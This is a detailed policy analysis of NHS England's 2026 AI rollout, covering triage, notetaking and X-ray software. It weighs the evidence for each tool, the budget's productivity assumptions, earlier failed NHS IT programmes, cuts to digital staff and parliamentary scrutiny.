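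The official counts of patients also differ. The June announcement says the software gave more than four million people a faster diagnosis or all-clear. In July, Gill said it had processed about 3.2 million chest X-rays and 80,000 CT scans, though her figures may be older. Even so, the four million probably includes everyone whose scan the software processed, and processing a scan with AI does not guarantee a faster result.

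Most of the time in these figures is spent waiting, since a radiologist needs only minutes to read an X-ray. The software can shorten the wait by moving suspicious images to the front of the queue. But trusts may also have hired radiologists or sent scans to outside companies in the same period, and a before-and-after average cannot separate these effects. A comparison with trusts that did not use the software would help, but ministers did not mention one.

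Accuracy matters as much as speed. A trial would need to count the cancers that radiologists found and missed with the software, and the healthy people they sent for unnecessary scans, but the published averages cover neither. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to recommend this kind of software for patients whom GPs refer with suspected lung cancer, though the government now calls the software "proven".

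### Should AI need the same evidence as a medicine?

*AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, a BMJ Group editorial on the July announcement, argues that the government should meet a higher standard when it commits public money on this scale, by deciding openly and on the basis of evidence. It contrasts digital technology with medicine, where a new drug needs a regulator's approval and an assessment by NICE, and doctors expect to see randomised trials before it is widely used. Medicine also has a clear line between private and public interests. The Next Web also reported warnings from health leaders that the evidence on productivity is thin.

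Great Ormond Street researchers set a similar standard in their checklist for choosing NHS technology. A product proposed for national use should be supported by randomised trials, large studies or well-powered NHS pilots. Their notetaking study fits the description of a large study or well-powered pilot better than the Sussex triage trial does.

Ministers reply that AI changes too quickly for a single test to be enough. Unlike a medicine, software may change every few weeks after its trial, so a trial of the 2026 version may reveal little about the one patients use in 2028. Gill told the Lords committee that the NHS should therefore assess AI before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards, requiring more evidence for riskier uses. Notetaking would start in outpatient clinics so that the NHS could learn what works before extending it.

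The committee had heard that research findings can take nine to 16 years to reach routine care. Thompson contrasted this with the two years he expects AI triage to take to spread from one practice to the whole country. If the tool works, patients will benefit many years earlier than they would at the usual pace. Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, has promised that the NHS will measure the results "rigorously".

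A staged rollout protects patients only if a bad result can stop it. NHS England announced the April 2028 date for AI triage before the London stage had produced any results. In the announcement, it did not specify what result would delay the national launch or who had the power to delay it. Ministers would find it awkward to announce that London had gone badly, because they have already promised the tool to every app user.

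The two arguments suit different tools. The government's approach suits notetaking fairly well, because a clinician sees each note, can correct it and can stop using the software the same day. Several studies found that the software helps staff, though their estimates of the time saved differ. The NHS still needs a regular count of serious errors, and figures from whole departments rather than from volunteers.

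Copilot needs even fewer patient safeguards, because staff use it mostly for office drafting. The main risk is wasting money. NHS England could cheaply test whether the licences are worth buying by comparing staff who receive them early with similar staff still waiting, using records of completed work instead of surveys.

The BMJ's standard fits AI triage much better. A wrong decision can delay treatment for a heart attack or sepsis, and the practice may not hear about it until the patient arrives at hospital. The standard also fits chest X-ray software, because a missed cancer may stay hidden for months. A radiologist still reads the image, which lowers the risk, but may look less closely if the software has marked it as normal.

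NHS England could meet that standard without stopping the rollout. The London stage covers the equivalent of roughly 20 average-sized GP practices. NHS England could recruit 40 practices, randomly choose which 20 start first, and compare emergency admissions, missed diagnoses and staff workload in the two groups. It could also randomise the order in which the remaining trusts receive X-ray software before 2029. The Wisconsin researchers used this method to test a notetaking tool, which every clinician in their trial eventually received.

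## How the AI rollout fits the government's plans for the NHS

NHS England set national dates for its AI tools before the trials had finished, probably in part because ministers had already built those tools into their plans. In July 2025 they promised an AI-enabled health service, and they set NHS budgets on the assumption that staff would treat more patients for every pound spent. The rollout is supposed to help achieve both. It depends on a bill still before Parliament and a patient record that nobody has built yet. Sixteen days after the announcement, the country had a new prime minister, chancellor and health secretary.

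### What the 10 Year Health Plan promised

The UK government published the 10 Year Health Plan on 3 July 2025, after Lord Darzi, a surgeon and former health minister, investigated the NHS and found it in "critical condition". *Fit for the future* (2025), the plan's executive summary, groups the main reforms into three shifts. "Hospital to community" means treating more people in GP practices, pharmacies, new neighbourhood health centres and their own homes. "Analogue to digital" covers the NHS App, shared records and software for staff. "Sickness to prevention" includes tobacco laws, school food and predicting disease from a person's genes.

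Ministers also promised to make the NHS "the most AI-enabled care system in the world" and every hospital "fully AI-enabled" within the plan's ten years. The summary includes no way to judge whether either aim has been met, but several of its narrower promises match parts of the July 2026 announcement.

| Promise of July 2025 | What NHS England announced in July 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Instant advice in the app and help finding the right service | AI triage | Promised by 2028; due for all app users by April 2028 |
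| An end to the "8am scramble" for GP appointments | AI triage | No date |
| Wider use of "AI scribes" | AI notetaking | Purchasing in 2026 and 2027; no end date |
| One patient record, under the patient's control | Single Patient Record | Promised in the app from 2028; fully working by March 2031 |

AI triage is the part of the rollout that most closely matches the government's plan. It appears there as My NHS GP, one of 11 named services in an app that ministers want to be "a full front door to the entire NHS".

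The "8am scramble" is the rush of patients phoning their practice as soon as the lines open, before the day's appointments run out. Ministers promised to end it by training thousands more GPs and putting online advice in the app. AI triage can shorten the phone queue, as it seems to have done in Sussex, and free some appointments by sending patients to a pharmacy, but it cannot supply more doctors for the patients who still need one.

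The tool could also affect how well the NHS appears to be doing. NHS England wants practices to see 90% of clinically urgent patients on the same day. If software helps to decide who is urgent, the more cautious its setting, the harder that target would be to reach.

Notetaking fits the plan less well. According to Digital Health News' *What does the 10 year health plan mean for digital?*, the government intended to run a framework procurement for it in 2026 and 2027, which would create a list of approved suppliers that trusts could buy from without a full competition each time. But NHS England is starting with outpatient appointments, and ministers want to "end hospital outpatients as we know it by 2035". O'Mahony reports that trusts delivered about 53 million outpatient follow-ups in 2024/25 at a cost of £9.0 billion, or about £170 each. Notetaking would make those appointments a little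 shorter, but under the plan many of them would not happen, because patients would ask for a follow-up only when they needed one, or staff would monitor patients at home. Clinicians can also use the software in neighbourhood health centres, so the money is not wasted, but time saved in outpatient clinics will matter less as the clinics shrink.

Neither tool does much for prevention, since both come into use only after a patient has asked for help.

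### What "around half of the commitments" counts

In July 2026 NHS England claimed that its technology improvements would "deliver around half of the commitments" in the 10 Year Health Plan. Six weeks later, it explained the figure in a footnote to *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology*: of all the plan's commitments, "around half refer to technology, digital and data systems".

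The programme alone will not deliver every government commitment that involves technology. Ending the 8am scramble depends on the extra GPs as well as the app. Ministers also promised more surgical robots and, by 2035, wearable health monitors for all NHS patients, but neither appears in NHS England's account of the £10 billion. The money runs out in March 2029, more than six years before the plan ends.

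Counting promises also gives each one the same weight. The King's Fund's *Truly fit for the future?* shows that the proposals in the 168-page document vary widely in size. One would require new dentists to work in the NHS, while another would change how the whole health budget is divided. A single login for staff counts as one commitment, and so does restoring the standard that 92% of patients start planned treatment within 18 weeks, which the NHS could miss even if all its technology worked.

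The share also depends on how finely one divides the promises. The app's 11 named services could count as one commitment or 11, and NHS England did not publish its list. The executive summary has about 80 main bullet points that make promises, and under a third of them (20 to 25, depending on whether genomics counts) refer to technology. The full plan has much more detail on digital services, so NHS England's figure of half may still be accurate. It would be fairer to say that about half of the plan's commitments involve technology, and that the £10 billion pays for some of that technology.

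Nobody has published a better measure. The UK government's *Impact statement* (2026), released in January, said a full assessment of the plan's costs and benefits was "not feasible" because many proposals were still at an early stage and local organisations would design them. It also said the pace of delivery would depend on future spending reviews. Without a cost or benefit for each commitment, there is no way to tell whether the technology commitments make up the larger or smaller part of the plan.

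### The 2% a year that the budget assumes

The government also needs the technology for financial reasons. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote in his foreword to the Department of Health and Social Care's full plan that an extra £29 billion would fund the reforms, better services and new technology. That money is enough only if the NHS becomes more productive.

NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* made this assumption a requirement in October 2025. Every trust and ICB must plan for productivity growth of at least 2% a year, which NHS England says the settlement "locks in", and for a balanced budget or surplus in each of the three years. By 2028/29 the NHS must also meet the 18-week standard and deal with 85% of A&E patients within four hours.

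Productivity growth of 2% a year adds up to 6.1% over three years, while the historical rate of about 0.6% would give 1.8%. At the lower rate, the NHS would need about 4.2% more staff and supplies to do the same work in 2028/29. On that year's planned budget of £226.1 billion, the difference is about £9.6 billion, almost as much as the whole three-year technology programme will cost.

Outside economists also thought the plans depended on raising NHS productivity. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, found that health would receive 90% of the planned increases in day-to-day departmental budgets. But it argued in June 2025 that whether this was enough would "depend a great deal" on reversing the fall in NHS productivity since the pandemic. The IFS, an economic research institute, calculated that the NHS was expected to deliver almost two-thirds of the productivity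 gains planned across public services. It thought AI might help, but that the size of the effect was very uncertain, and noted that recent governments had also promised to digitise services.

So far the NHS has beaten the target with little help from AI. Hospital productivity grew by 2.7% in 2024/25 and by 2.6% in the first half of 2025/26, according to O'Mahony. Between April and November 2025, trusts spent 42% less on agency staff than a year earlier, and emergency patients spent 1.8% fewer days in hospital beds. Much of this improvement is recovery from 2020/21, when productivity fell by about a quarter, and productivity has not fully returned to its earlier level. Such gains also get harder to repeat, because a trust that has nearly stopped using agency staff has little left to cut.

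O'Mahony therefore separates two sources of growth: bringing weaker hospitals up to the standard of the best, which accounts for most of the current plan, and improving the best hospitals, for which she looks to technology. She expects the balance to shift towards technology during the three years, and wrote that this "can only be achieved" through a large-scale transformation of NHS systems.

AI triage is unlikely to contribute much because it only becomes available to every app user in April 2028, the first month of the settlement's final year. Trusts and practices must therefore achieve most of the first two years' 2% without it. Notetaking can help sooner, and ordinary software is already helping. O'Mahony cites growing evidence that waiting lists improve by 2.5% to 3% at trusts fully connected to the NHS App's core services. Technology could do much of what the budget requires even if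 the AI tools work less well than hoped.

The 10 Year Health Plan also gives ministers a way to save money from the time freed up, without dismissing anyone. They expect the NHS to have fewer staff in 2035 than the previous government's workforce plan projected. If AI notetaking gives each doctor more time for patients, the NHS can recruit fewer doctors than it would otherwise have needed. NHS England supports this approach in its planning framework, arguing that the amount of care must be able to grow faster than the workforce. The danger is that trusts will hold back recruitment before they know how much time the software saves. A trust that plans for a saving of five minutes per patient will be short of staff if the saving turns out to be one minute.

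The impact statement also gives reason for caution about timing. Officials reviewed earlier attempts to move care out of hospitals and found mixed effects on cost. In Mid-Nottinghamshire, where hospitals, GPs and social care worked more closely together, A&E visits fell by 4.3% and emergency admissions by 6.7%, but the reductions took between two and six years to appear. In the Vanguards, a national programme of similar projects, early falls in emergency admissions faded quickly after the funding stopped. None of these projects tested AI, but they are relevant to AI triage because the tool reduces hospital work only if community services can look after the patients it sends to them.

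### Three routes from pilot to national use

Members of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee wanted to know why successful NHS pilots so rarely spread. At their hearing on 7 July 2026, three days after the announcement, Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer, set out three routes for AI.

The first is for his own team to build and distribute a tool. Trusts have often been free to ignore such tools, and Thompson wanted to come "close to mandation" for the most valuable ones. Preet Kaur Gill, the innovation minister, told the committee that she and Thompson would write to trusts naming three tools on the Federated Data Platform that they must use. When a peer asked who had the power to insist, Thompson said he would make a recommendation and ministers would decide.

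On the second route, a local organisation finds a useful product and NHS England extends it nationally. AI triage is the main example. Another may be Deep Medical's software, which analyses patient data and offers people alternative appointments. Gill credited it with contributing to a fall of nearly a third in missed appointments in Mid and South Essex, and NHS England plans to extend it to many more trusts. An advantage of this route is that staff have already used the product with real patients, but they chose it for local reasons. Thompson described embedding the Sussex technology in the NHS App, so a supplier that suited one rural practice could serve 41 million people unless NHS England holds a new competition.

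Notetaking follows the third route, local choice within national guidance. Each trust picks its own supplier, so the NHS will repeat some purchasing work many times. NHS England's guidance favours products built into the electronic patient record, which Thompson called the best way of getting the data in.

Baroness Willis of Summertown told Thompson that the third route filled her with dread. The committee had repeatedly heard that innovation flourishes near universities and research hospitals, and that poorer areas miss out. Thompson pointed to the extra money and help for less advanced trusts, which should get them started. It is less certain that they can keep paying, because trusts often use their transformation budgets to cover other spending pressures, as Lord Willis of Knaresborough noted.

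In the 10 Year Health Plan, ministers proposed requiring NHS organisations to reserve at least 3% of their annual spending for one-off investment in changing services. Applied to this year's £205.2 billion limit on day-to-day spending, the rule would set aside about £6 billion, nearly twice the technology programme's average annual funding. A trust that must also balance its budget every year will be tempted to spend the reserved money on something more urgent.

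Fiona Bride, the interim commercial director for the NHS and the health department, said a new national healthtech access programme will work much like the system for medicines. If NICE finds a product cost-effective, the NHS will have to fund it. Some AI tools will not suit that process, so her team has begun work on an alternative. She also wants an "innovation passport" that would let a supplier prove just once that its product meets national requirements. At present, she said, a supplier may have to satisfy 200 different people.

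The NHS has no specific national targets for adopting innovations. Thompson thought such targets were a good idea but preferred for now to look for effects on waiting times. This approach avoids rewarding trusts for buying software they barely use, but it makes it harder to see which trusts are falling behind.

### Rules that are still being written

Thompson placed all three routes under a national AI road map, which NHS England was still developing when it announced the rollout in July 2026.

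Gill described the road map as a regulatory framework, but a separate body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, is mainly responsible for the rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up the commission. Thompson expected it to report in September 2026 and said "we will probably build a plan from there". Even if the report arrived on time, officials would have about 19 months to turn it into working rules before AI triage reaches every app user.

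He outlined three ideas from the commission's interim work. Regulators should weigh the harm of going without an AI tool as well as the harm of using it. They should check tools continuously instead of approving them once. And the rules should depend on what a tool is for.

The first idea is sensible in principle. If some patients now give up after waiting too long on the phone, a tool that makes occasional mistakes could still leave patients safer overall. But the comparison requires good estimates of both the benefits and the risks, and the national evidence for AI triage is mainly a shorter phone queue at one practice. A regulator who weighs an optimistic guess about the benefits against unmeasured risks could approve a harmful product.

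Under continuous checking, it is difficult to decide how much a supplier may change a product before it needs a full new review. Thompson said the regulators would have to "learn by doing". The MHRA already runs a scheme called the AI Airlock, in which companies test new products under controlled conditions with regulators and clinicians.

Thompson and the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, have already applied the third idea. They agreed that AI notetakers are administrative tools that do not need severe scrutiny, while software for diagnosis or triage needs oversight. This broadly matches the risks, although notetakers have sometimes recorded made-up diagnoses. If suppliers add suggested diagnoses or treatments, the "administrative" label will no longer be accurate.

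### The record, the merger and the buildings

AI notetaking needs little from Parliament because it works with records that trusts already hold, but the Single Patient Record needs much more. The UK government (2025) promised in its press release launching the 10 Year Health Plan that patients would see the record in the app from 2028, and ministers planned to introduce it first in maternity care. In July 2026 Gill told peers that "we have not yet built" it and that work on its architecture was just starting. Companies had not yet bid for the contract.

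GPs hold much of the information the national record needs. Each practice is the data controller for its patients' records and is legally responsible for how it uses and shares them. Gill said GPs would have to give permission before their data could enter the national record, and acknowledged that their views on sharing differed. Thompson said GPs would remain controllers of their own records, while the national programme would become a controller of the data it pulls in. The Health Bill covers secondary uses of the record, such as research. If Parliament accepts those provisions, the law will settle questions about these uses that officials would otherwise have to negotiate with about 6,000 practices.

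AI triage can operate without the Single Patient Record, but it would have less information about the person asking for help. Thompson also warned that the app works better in some places than others because some GP computer systems connect to it poorly. Patients in the worst-connected areas may therefore get a weaker version of the tool in 2028, whether or not the bill passes.

Reorganisation is another risk. When ministers decided to merge NHS England into the Department of Health and Social Care, they also committed to halving central staff. Gill told the committee that the merger "should not affect this process". Thompson and Bride's positions give her view some support, since they already hold joint posts in both organisations and would not need to hand over to anyone. But large digital projects depend on many people below their level. The NHS App alone has 170 specialists working on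 how patients use it.

The local ICBs are shrinking too. There were 42 when officials wrote the impact statement, and they must cut their headcount by half, or about 12,500 jobs, while some of them merge. The officials accepted that this could limit the boards' capacity to move care out of hospitals fast enough. Their capacity matters for AI triage because ICBs fund GP technology and plan the community services the tool will send people to.

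Those services also need premises. On 8 July 2026, four days after the AI announcement, the government published its 10 Year Capital Plan for buildings, equipment and technology. The Department of Health and Social Care's *10 Year Capital Plan to rebuild NHS* (2026) describes its aims as modernising hospitals, upgrading GP surgeries and bringing care closer to patients' homes. The two announcements are connected because an app that directs people away from A&E is of little use if the local surgery has no room for them.

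The technology programme and the neighbourhood health centres also compete for money. The Resolution Foundation described the health capital settlement as flat in real terms over the three years, and the Department of Health and Social Care must take its £4.4 billion of technology capital from the same budget that pays for roofs and scanners. Neighbourhood health centres may be cheaper to build and maintain than hospital premises, but according to the impact statement, the savings may come only in the long run, after the NHS has paid to set the centres up.

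### After the change of government

Keir Starmer resigned on 20 July 2026, and Andy Burnham, Labour's new leader, became prime minister the same day, according to Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists John Healey as chancellor. Marshall's *Yvette Cooper named health secretary* (2026) reports that Cooper, until then foreign secretary, replaced James Murray. Cooper thus took over responsibility for the technologies that Murray said he had personally chosen to prioritise, little more than two weeks after he announced them.

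The new government does not appear to have cut or redirected the £10 billion, or to have formally decided to keep it. The best evidence that the programme survived is NHS England's transparency page of 18 August, published four weeks after Burnham took office. It presents the investment as allocated and lists the programmes as current. The only documented change to the sum is an earlier increase, in the November 2025 Budget. The King's Fund described the Budget's £300 million of technology capital for 2027/28 as "genuinely new" money on top of the £10 billion.

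Healey's first Budget, on 28 October 2026, left less room for such additions. HM Treasury said the official economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expected UK debt interest to average £14 billion a year more than it had forecast in the spring, because war in the Middle East had pushed up borrowing costs. Healey ruled out broad-based tax rises and deferred his longer-term choices to the next spending review and a new government-wide "10 Year Plan", which is separate from the one for health.

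He did find money for AI, and City AM put the total for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. Most of the items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) have little to do with the NHS. They include £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

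The £140 million for AI firms whose products the NHS will use, equal to 1.4% of the £10 billion, is more closely related to the rollout, but it supports suppliers and does not give trusts a budget to buy from them. In July, Lord Drayson, a former science minister, complained to Gill that British health technology companies find it easier to sell abroad than to the NHS, and struggle to attract investors if they make the NHS their main customer. The investment addresses this complaint and will keep such companies going for a while, but they will still need orders from trusts. NHS England's preference for notetakers built into existing record systems may favour established suppliers.

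Healey also announced a set of conditions for data centres in Britain. "When the NHS uses AI to treat patients, we want that data here," he told MPs, according to Pye. Thompson had explained to peers that the NHS owns and controls its data, that most of the companies hosting it are American, and that the AI models can come from anywhere. Drayson pointed out that an American host falls under the US CLOUD Act, which can oblige American companies to hand over data they keep in other countries. His objection would still apply to an American-owned data centre in Britain, even though the data would be where Healey wants it.

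Any change to the programme before the 2027 Spending Review is most likely to come from the Budget's review of NHS productivity and AI. Healey said the review was meant to let staff "spend time with patients, not admin" and to help reduce government spending. These aims can conflict, because the NHS saves no money if doctors use the time saved to talk to patients for longer.

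## What audits and outside reviewers say about delivery

The productivity review that Healey announced will examine a health service with a poor record on large technology programmes. Almost every trust now has an electronic patient record (EPR) system, so the £10 billion programme starts from a better position than its predecessors. But fewer than a third of trusts can exchange data fully between systems, and the government is cutting the staff who would have to connect them. Outside reviewers mostly support the spending but have doubts, mainly about staffing, training and old equipment.

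### Three earlier attempts

Tony Blair's government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 as a ten-year reform, promising that anyone caring for a patient could see that patient's record. In 2011 the coalition government decided to dismantle it. The programme cost an estimated £9.8 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in the NHS* (2020). Some parts, including the Spine and electronic prescriptions, worked and are still in use, but the detailed care records ran into serious difficulties.

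*Anatomy of Success* (Otto, 2026), a report for the Fabian Society, a Labour-affiliated think tank, puts the cost at £7.3 billion and the benefits at £3.7 billion, about half the cost. The IT company HCLTech supported Otto's work. The lower cost figure probably covers only the money spent by about the time the programme ended.

The Wachter Review, a 2016 study of NHS computing, identified six causes of the failure. The programme's leaders concentrated on technology and paid too little attention to how staff would have to change their work. They imposed standard systems from above, rushed under political pressure, gave trusts too little support and signed contracts with near-impossible deadlines. The leaders also kept changing. One minister later recalled that "IT became the enemy", according to Otto. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reviewed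 the six causes and found that the NHS still faced risks from all of them.

Political haste and changes of leadership are the problems most likely to recur. AI triage has a national launch date but no results yet from its London stage, and Yvette Cooper is the third health secretary since the government allocated the money. Notetaking is less exposed to this kind of failure because each trust chooses its own supplier.

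In 2013 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, set the NHS a target to go paperless by 2018. The government committed £4.7 billion to digital work between 2016-17 and 2020-21, but the NHS missed the target. National bodies replaced it with a vaguer target for trusts to reach a "core level of digitisation" by 2024. Otto reports that in July 2025 the NHS was still spending £230 million a year on paper records.

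Auditors struggled to judge progress on the 2014 digital strategy because some of its objectives were unclear and officials had reorganised the work partway through. The same could easily happen with ministers' aim for every hospital to be "fully AI-enabled" by 2035. They have not defined the phrase, so a later government could declare success or set a new target.

The third attempt was the strategy behind the 2024 target. NHS England expected it to cost £8.1 billion, most of it by 2023-24. NHS England first based its estimate on one trust, then roughly halved it after using data from 14 trusts. The National Audit Office still considered the data very limited. It also saw a significant risk that trusts would be unwilling or unable to pay the £3 billion that national bodies expected from them.

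*Frontline Digitisation Programme* (Jones, 2025) reports that 56% of trusts met the government's digital standards by November 2025. Samantha Jones, DHSC's permanent secretary, was confident that this would rise to 70% by March 2026, which would require about one trust in seven to reach the standards in four months. Officials may have changed how they measure the standards since 2020, but on this evidence the NHS missed the 2024 target by a wide margin.

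Relying on trusts' own money could cause trouble again. Frontline Productivity uses matched funding, and its £300 million for outdated equipment is meant to "catalyse" spending by trusts. In 2020 NHS England estimated that trusts spent less than 2% of their budgets on technology, against a recommended 5%. If that share has not changed, adding the whole £10 billion programme, about 1.6% of NHS spending, would still leave technology spending below 5%.

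However, national funding is much higher than it was. The £8.1 billion included £5.1 billion from national bodies over five years, and another £1.6 billion went to systems already in use. Together these come to about £1.3 billion a year. The present programme averages £3.3 billion a year, two and a half times as much before adjusting for inflation.

A data project can also fail if patients don't trust it. In 2016 the NHS closed care.data, which would have collected GP records for research and other purposes, after losing public trust. About two million more people withdrew permission to share their data after a later scheme, GP Data for Planning and Research, was launched. The Single Patient Record will need much of the same information. Otto reports that 61% of people wrongly believe a single record already exists, which suggests that the NHS has explained its use of data poorly. She wants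 patients to be able to use the NHS App from the first day to see and control who uses their record.

The government has promised that the Federated Data Platform's data will stay in the UK and that nobody may sell it, but officials have blacked out so much of the contract that outsiders cannot check the arrangements. Digital Health reports that the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient confidentiality, has asked NHS England how staff of Palantir, the platform's supplier, gained access to patient data.

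### What trusts have to build on

After the £8.1 billion strategy, the NHS focused on getting an EPR into every trust. The Frontline Digitisation programme had a lifetime cost of just over £2 billion and offered matched funding to more than 160 trusts. Jones expected all trusts to have an EPR, or to be installing one, by March 2026. She put the ratio of benefits to costs at 4.45 but cautioned that the benefits depended on how well each trust used its system.

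The 2025 Digital Maturity Assessment, NHS England's survey of how well organisations use technology, found that 93% of trusts had an electronic patient record (EPR), but only 30% had fully integrated data flows to and from other systems.

AI notetaking software is more useful if it can read the patient's name, medicines and history before the appointment. Afterwards, it has to put the approved note into the right record, ideally with any resulting letters or test requests. If the software doesn't connect to the record system, a clinician has to copy the text across and make sure it goes to the right patient. At the observed sites in the Great Ormond Street study, the median consultation shortened by a minute and a half, so a minute of copying would use up most of that gain.

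The 30% figure covers data flows in general, not notetaking specifically. An AI notetaker built into a trust's EPR can save a note there even if the EPR connects badly to other systems, but the note may then stay inside that hospital. A GP or a second hospital would have to wait for a letter or search another system, and the NHS would get less value from the note.

Nearly all providers can open shared care records, which show information from other local organisations, but NHS England found that staff often have to use several systems to do so. Half of providers reported that their patients' online access was fragmented, which will matter more as the NHS App becomes the main way into the service. About a quarter did not fully understand their technical debt, the work they have put off on ageing systems. Those providers will struggle to say how much of the £300 million they need.

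Staff also know too little about the systems they already have. In NHS England's 2024 survey of EPR users, 60% of doctors and 70% of nurses wanted more training, and 44% of respondents had received none since joining their organisation. NHS England says regular training can save 50 to 60 minutes of clinical time a week. That is just over 2% of a 40-hour week, about the same as the productivity gain the NHS must make each year. Training staff to use existing software needs no AI and could be one of the cheapest ways to save time.

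Equipment is a problem for office staff too. In October 2026 Healthcare Management reported an analysis of YouGov data in which 92% of NHS corporate, managerial and support staff lost time to IT problems every week. Many of them are likely to be among the 505,000 people receiving Microsoft Copilot, which will help them less if their computers are unreliable.

Some evidence suggests that better systems improve hospital performance. Large hospital trusts in the top quarter for digital maturity are 8% more productive than those in the bottom quarter, and their patients' average stay is 4% shorter. But this may be because well-managed trusts are better at both technology and treating patients. Following the same trusts before and after they improved their systems would give a fairer estimate of the productivity gain, which would probably be smaller than 8%.

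The government has accepted that the NHS needs to connect its systems. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires DHSC to set technical standards and make suppliers follow them, but in January 2026 officials were still working out how to enforce this. The Act could fix an old weakness, since in 2020 only three of the ten sets of standards the NHS had identified were ready. Mackey and Jones told MPs in May that the proposed design for connecting records would appear towards the end of 2026. They had earlier promised to set out by April how they would replace old equipment and connect systems, but moved that date to the winter.

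### Cuts to digital staff

The unpublished delivery plan of March 2026 treated staffing cuts as a bigger threat than the technology. According to Digital Health, the plan warned that national and local staffing problems could leave about 35% of digital posts vacant, so its ambitions "may not be deliverable". Jon Hoeksma, whose firm saw the plan, said up to 35% of roles were already unfilled.

A shortage of digital staff makes the rest of the programme harder to deliver. Each trust that adopts notetaking needs people to connect it to the electronic patient record (EPR), set up accounts, train clinicians and investigate errors. Suppliers can do some of this for a fee, but they cannot decide how a clinic should change its appointments. A trust short of digital staff may also put urgent repairs ahead of the new tools.

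The government is partly responsible for the shortage. It aims to cut about 18,000 posts, half of the total, across DHSC, NHS England and the ICBs, and to save over £1 billion a year by the end of this Parliament, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. NHS England has offered staff voluntary redundancy, and people with skills that technology companies want are often the most willing to take it.

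In the same month as the plan, NHS England's board committee on technology called the redundancy scheme a "material and currently unmitigated risk" because it was drawing scarce specialists away from cyber security, Bailie reports. The committee suspected the underlying cause was that the NHS needs to be digital but does not know how to develop a technology workforce.

The committee was also concerned that the Cyber Accelerator, a programme of wide-ranging cyber security improvements, lacked clear priorities and overlapped with a second programme on keeping essential systems running. Another concern was slow progress on a national exercise, which the board had requested, to practise running the NHS after a severe cyber attack. The committee wanted the exercise to focus on how managers would make decisions and keep services going, rather than on how engineers would restore the computers. Such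 exercises will become more important as the NHS puts triage and patient records into national systems, because one attack could then disrupt care across the country.

NHS England has acted on part of this. It is moving strategic and policy decisions on cyber security into the Cyber Accelerator and has returned the second programme to its original job of protecting the most critical systems. The committee also asked for a new plan that prioritises work that is both urgent and important. In March it had no solution to the loss of specialists.

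The committee also reviewed proposals to speed up parts of the 10 Year Health Plan. It welcomed the idea, but nobody had yet assessed whether the work was technically or operationally possible. Detailed work on the technology that neighbourhood health services would need had not begun, because there was no clear vision to design for. Yet that month's delivery plan set aside £1.25 billion for services outside hospital. Without a specification, buyers often spend such money on products that suppliers already sell.

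By May the staffing problem had delayed work the government had promised Parliament. Mackey and Jones attributed the later date for connecting systems partly to a "temporary pause" in recruiting digital specialists during the merger of NHS England into DHSC. Their letter makes it harder to accept Preet Kaur Gill's assurance to peers two months later that the merger should not affect the technology programme.

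The National Audit Office has seen the same effect in the New Hospital Programme, which is rebuilding hospitals at a cost of £60 billion. Senior staff left after the government announced the merger, and recruitment freezes kept vacancies open, according to the office's January 2026 update, as reported in *NHS England abolition 'is hampering £60bn New Hospital Programme'* (Dunton, 2026).

Ministers' main answer to the shortage is the money, expertise and help with change that Rob Thompson promised to less advanced trusts. This should help most where a trust has a few capable people who need support, but it will do less where posts are vacant, unless the national team, which is also shrinking, can lend its own staff.

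### Parliament's committees and the government's replies

The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public spending gives value for money, has repeatedly criticised NHS technology. In January 2025 it called the move to digital in parts of the service "glacially slow", with some trusts still using fax machines, according to The Independent. It also complained that the NHS had used technology money to cover deficits. NHS England (2025) accused the committee of "basic factual inaccuracies" and of misunderstanding NHS finances.

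The Public Accounts Committee wanted DHSC and NHS England to track and report what they spend on digital technology and what it achieves, according to Healthcare Management's *'Out of ideas and remarkably complacent', PAC report findings*. NHS England has since published estimated benefits for each programme and monthly productivity figures for trusts. This meets part of the request, but without a full breakdown of the £10 billion, Parliament cannot compare what a programme achieves with what it cost.

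Ministers can still cut capital budgets, even though fiscal rules now protect them from such transfers. The day before the October 2026 Budget, The Lowdown's *Budget set to cut NHS capital funds* (2026) reported that money for NHS buildings and equipment would fall to help pay for defence, and that most departments were losing 1% of their capital budgets. The Lowdown is a campaigning website, and it did not report a specific cut to technology. A 1% cut to the £4.4 billion of technology capital would be £44 million, which is small but more than the Cyber Improvement programme's whole capital budget.

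In November 2025, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee warned in *Reducing NHS waiting times for elective care* of a "significant risk" that the government was treating digital solutions as a "cure-all". According to the Clinical Services Journal's *Billions spent to tackle NHS waiting lists*, they also doubted that digital services could reach every patient, because some people will always find the technology too difficult.

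The Royal College of Physicians' *Outpatient transformation key to reducing waiting lists* says physicians often lack the right IT to see outpatients remotely. The college wanted a funded plan to replace old systems, which it said would be a major step forward.

In its reply of January 2026, the government accepted the committee's recommendations on digital technology. The table sets out its main answers.

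| What MPs asked | The government's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| How technology will change planned care | Alongside changes to how staff work, with AI notetaking freeing clinicians' time | How many more patients trusts will treat as a result |
| How the NHS will replace old IT and connect its systems | Frontline Productivity, new technical standards and closer oversight of trusts | The full cost, and the design for connecting records |
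| Whether the 10 Year Health Plan has enough money for its digital changes | The plan is affordable within the 2025 Spending Review settlement | What the digital changes will cost |

The answer on money is the weakest. HM Treasury marked the recommendation as "implemented" and, as support, cited the size of the budget again, including the £10 billion. That budget can't show that the plan is affordable unless the plan's costs are known. In the same month, the government's own impact statement called a full assessment of those costs "not feasible".

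The government's answer on old equipment also holds local trust leaders "ultimately" responsible for keeping their systems modern. That is reasonable for a well-funded hospital, but a trust that has postponed repairs for ten years is unlikely to catch up just because ministers are watching it more closely.

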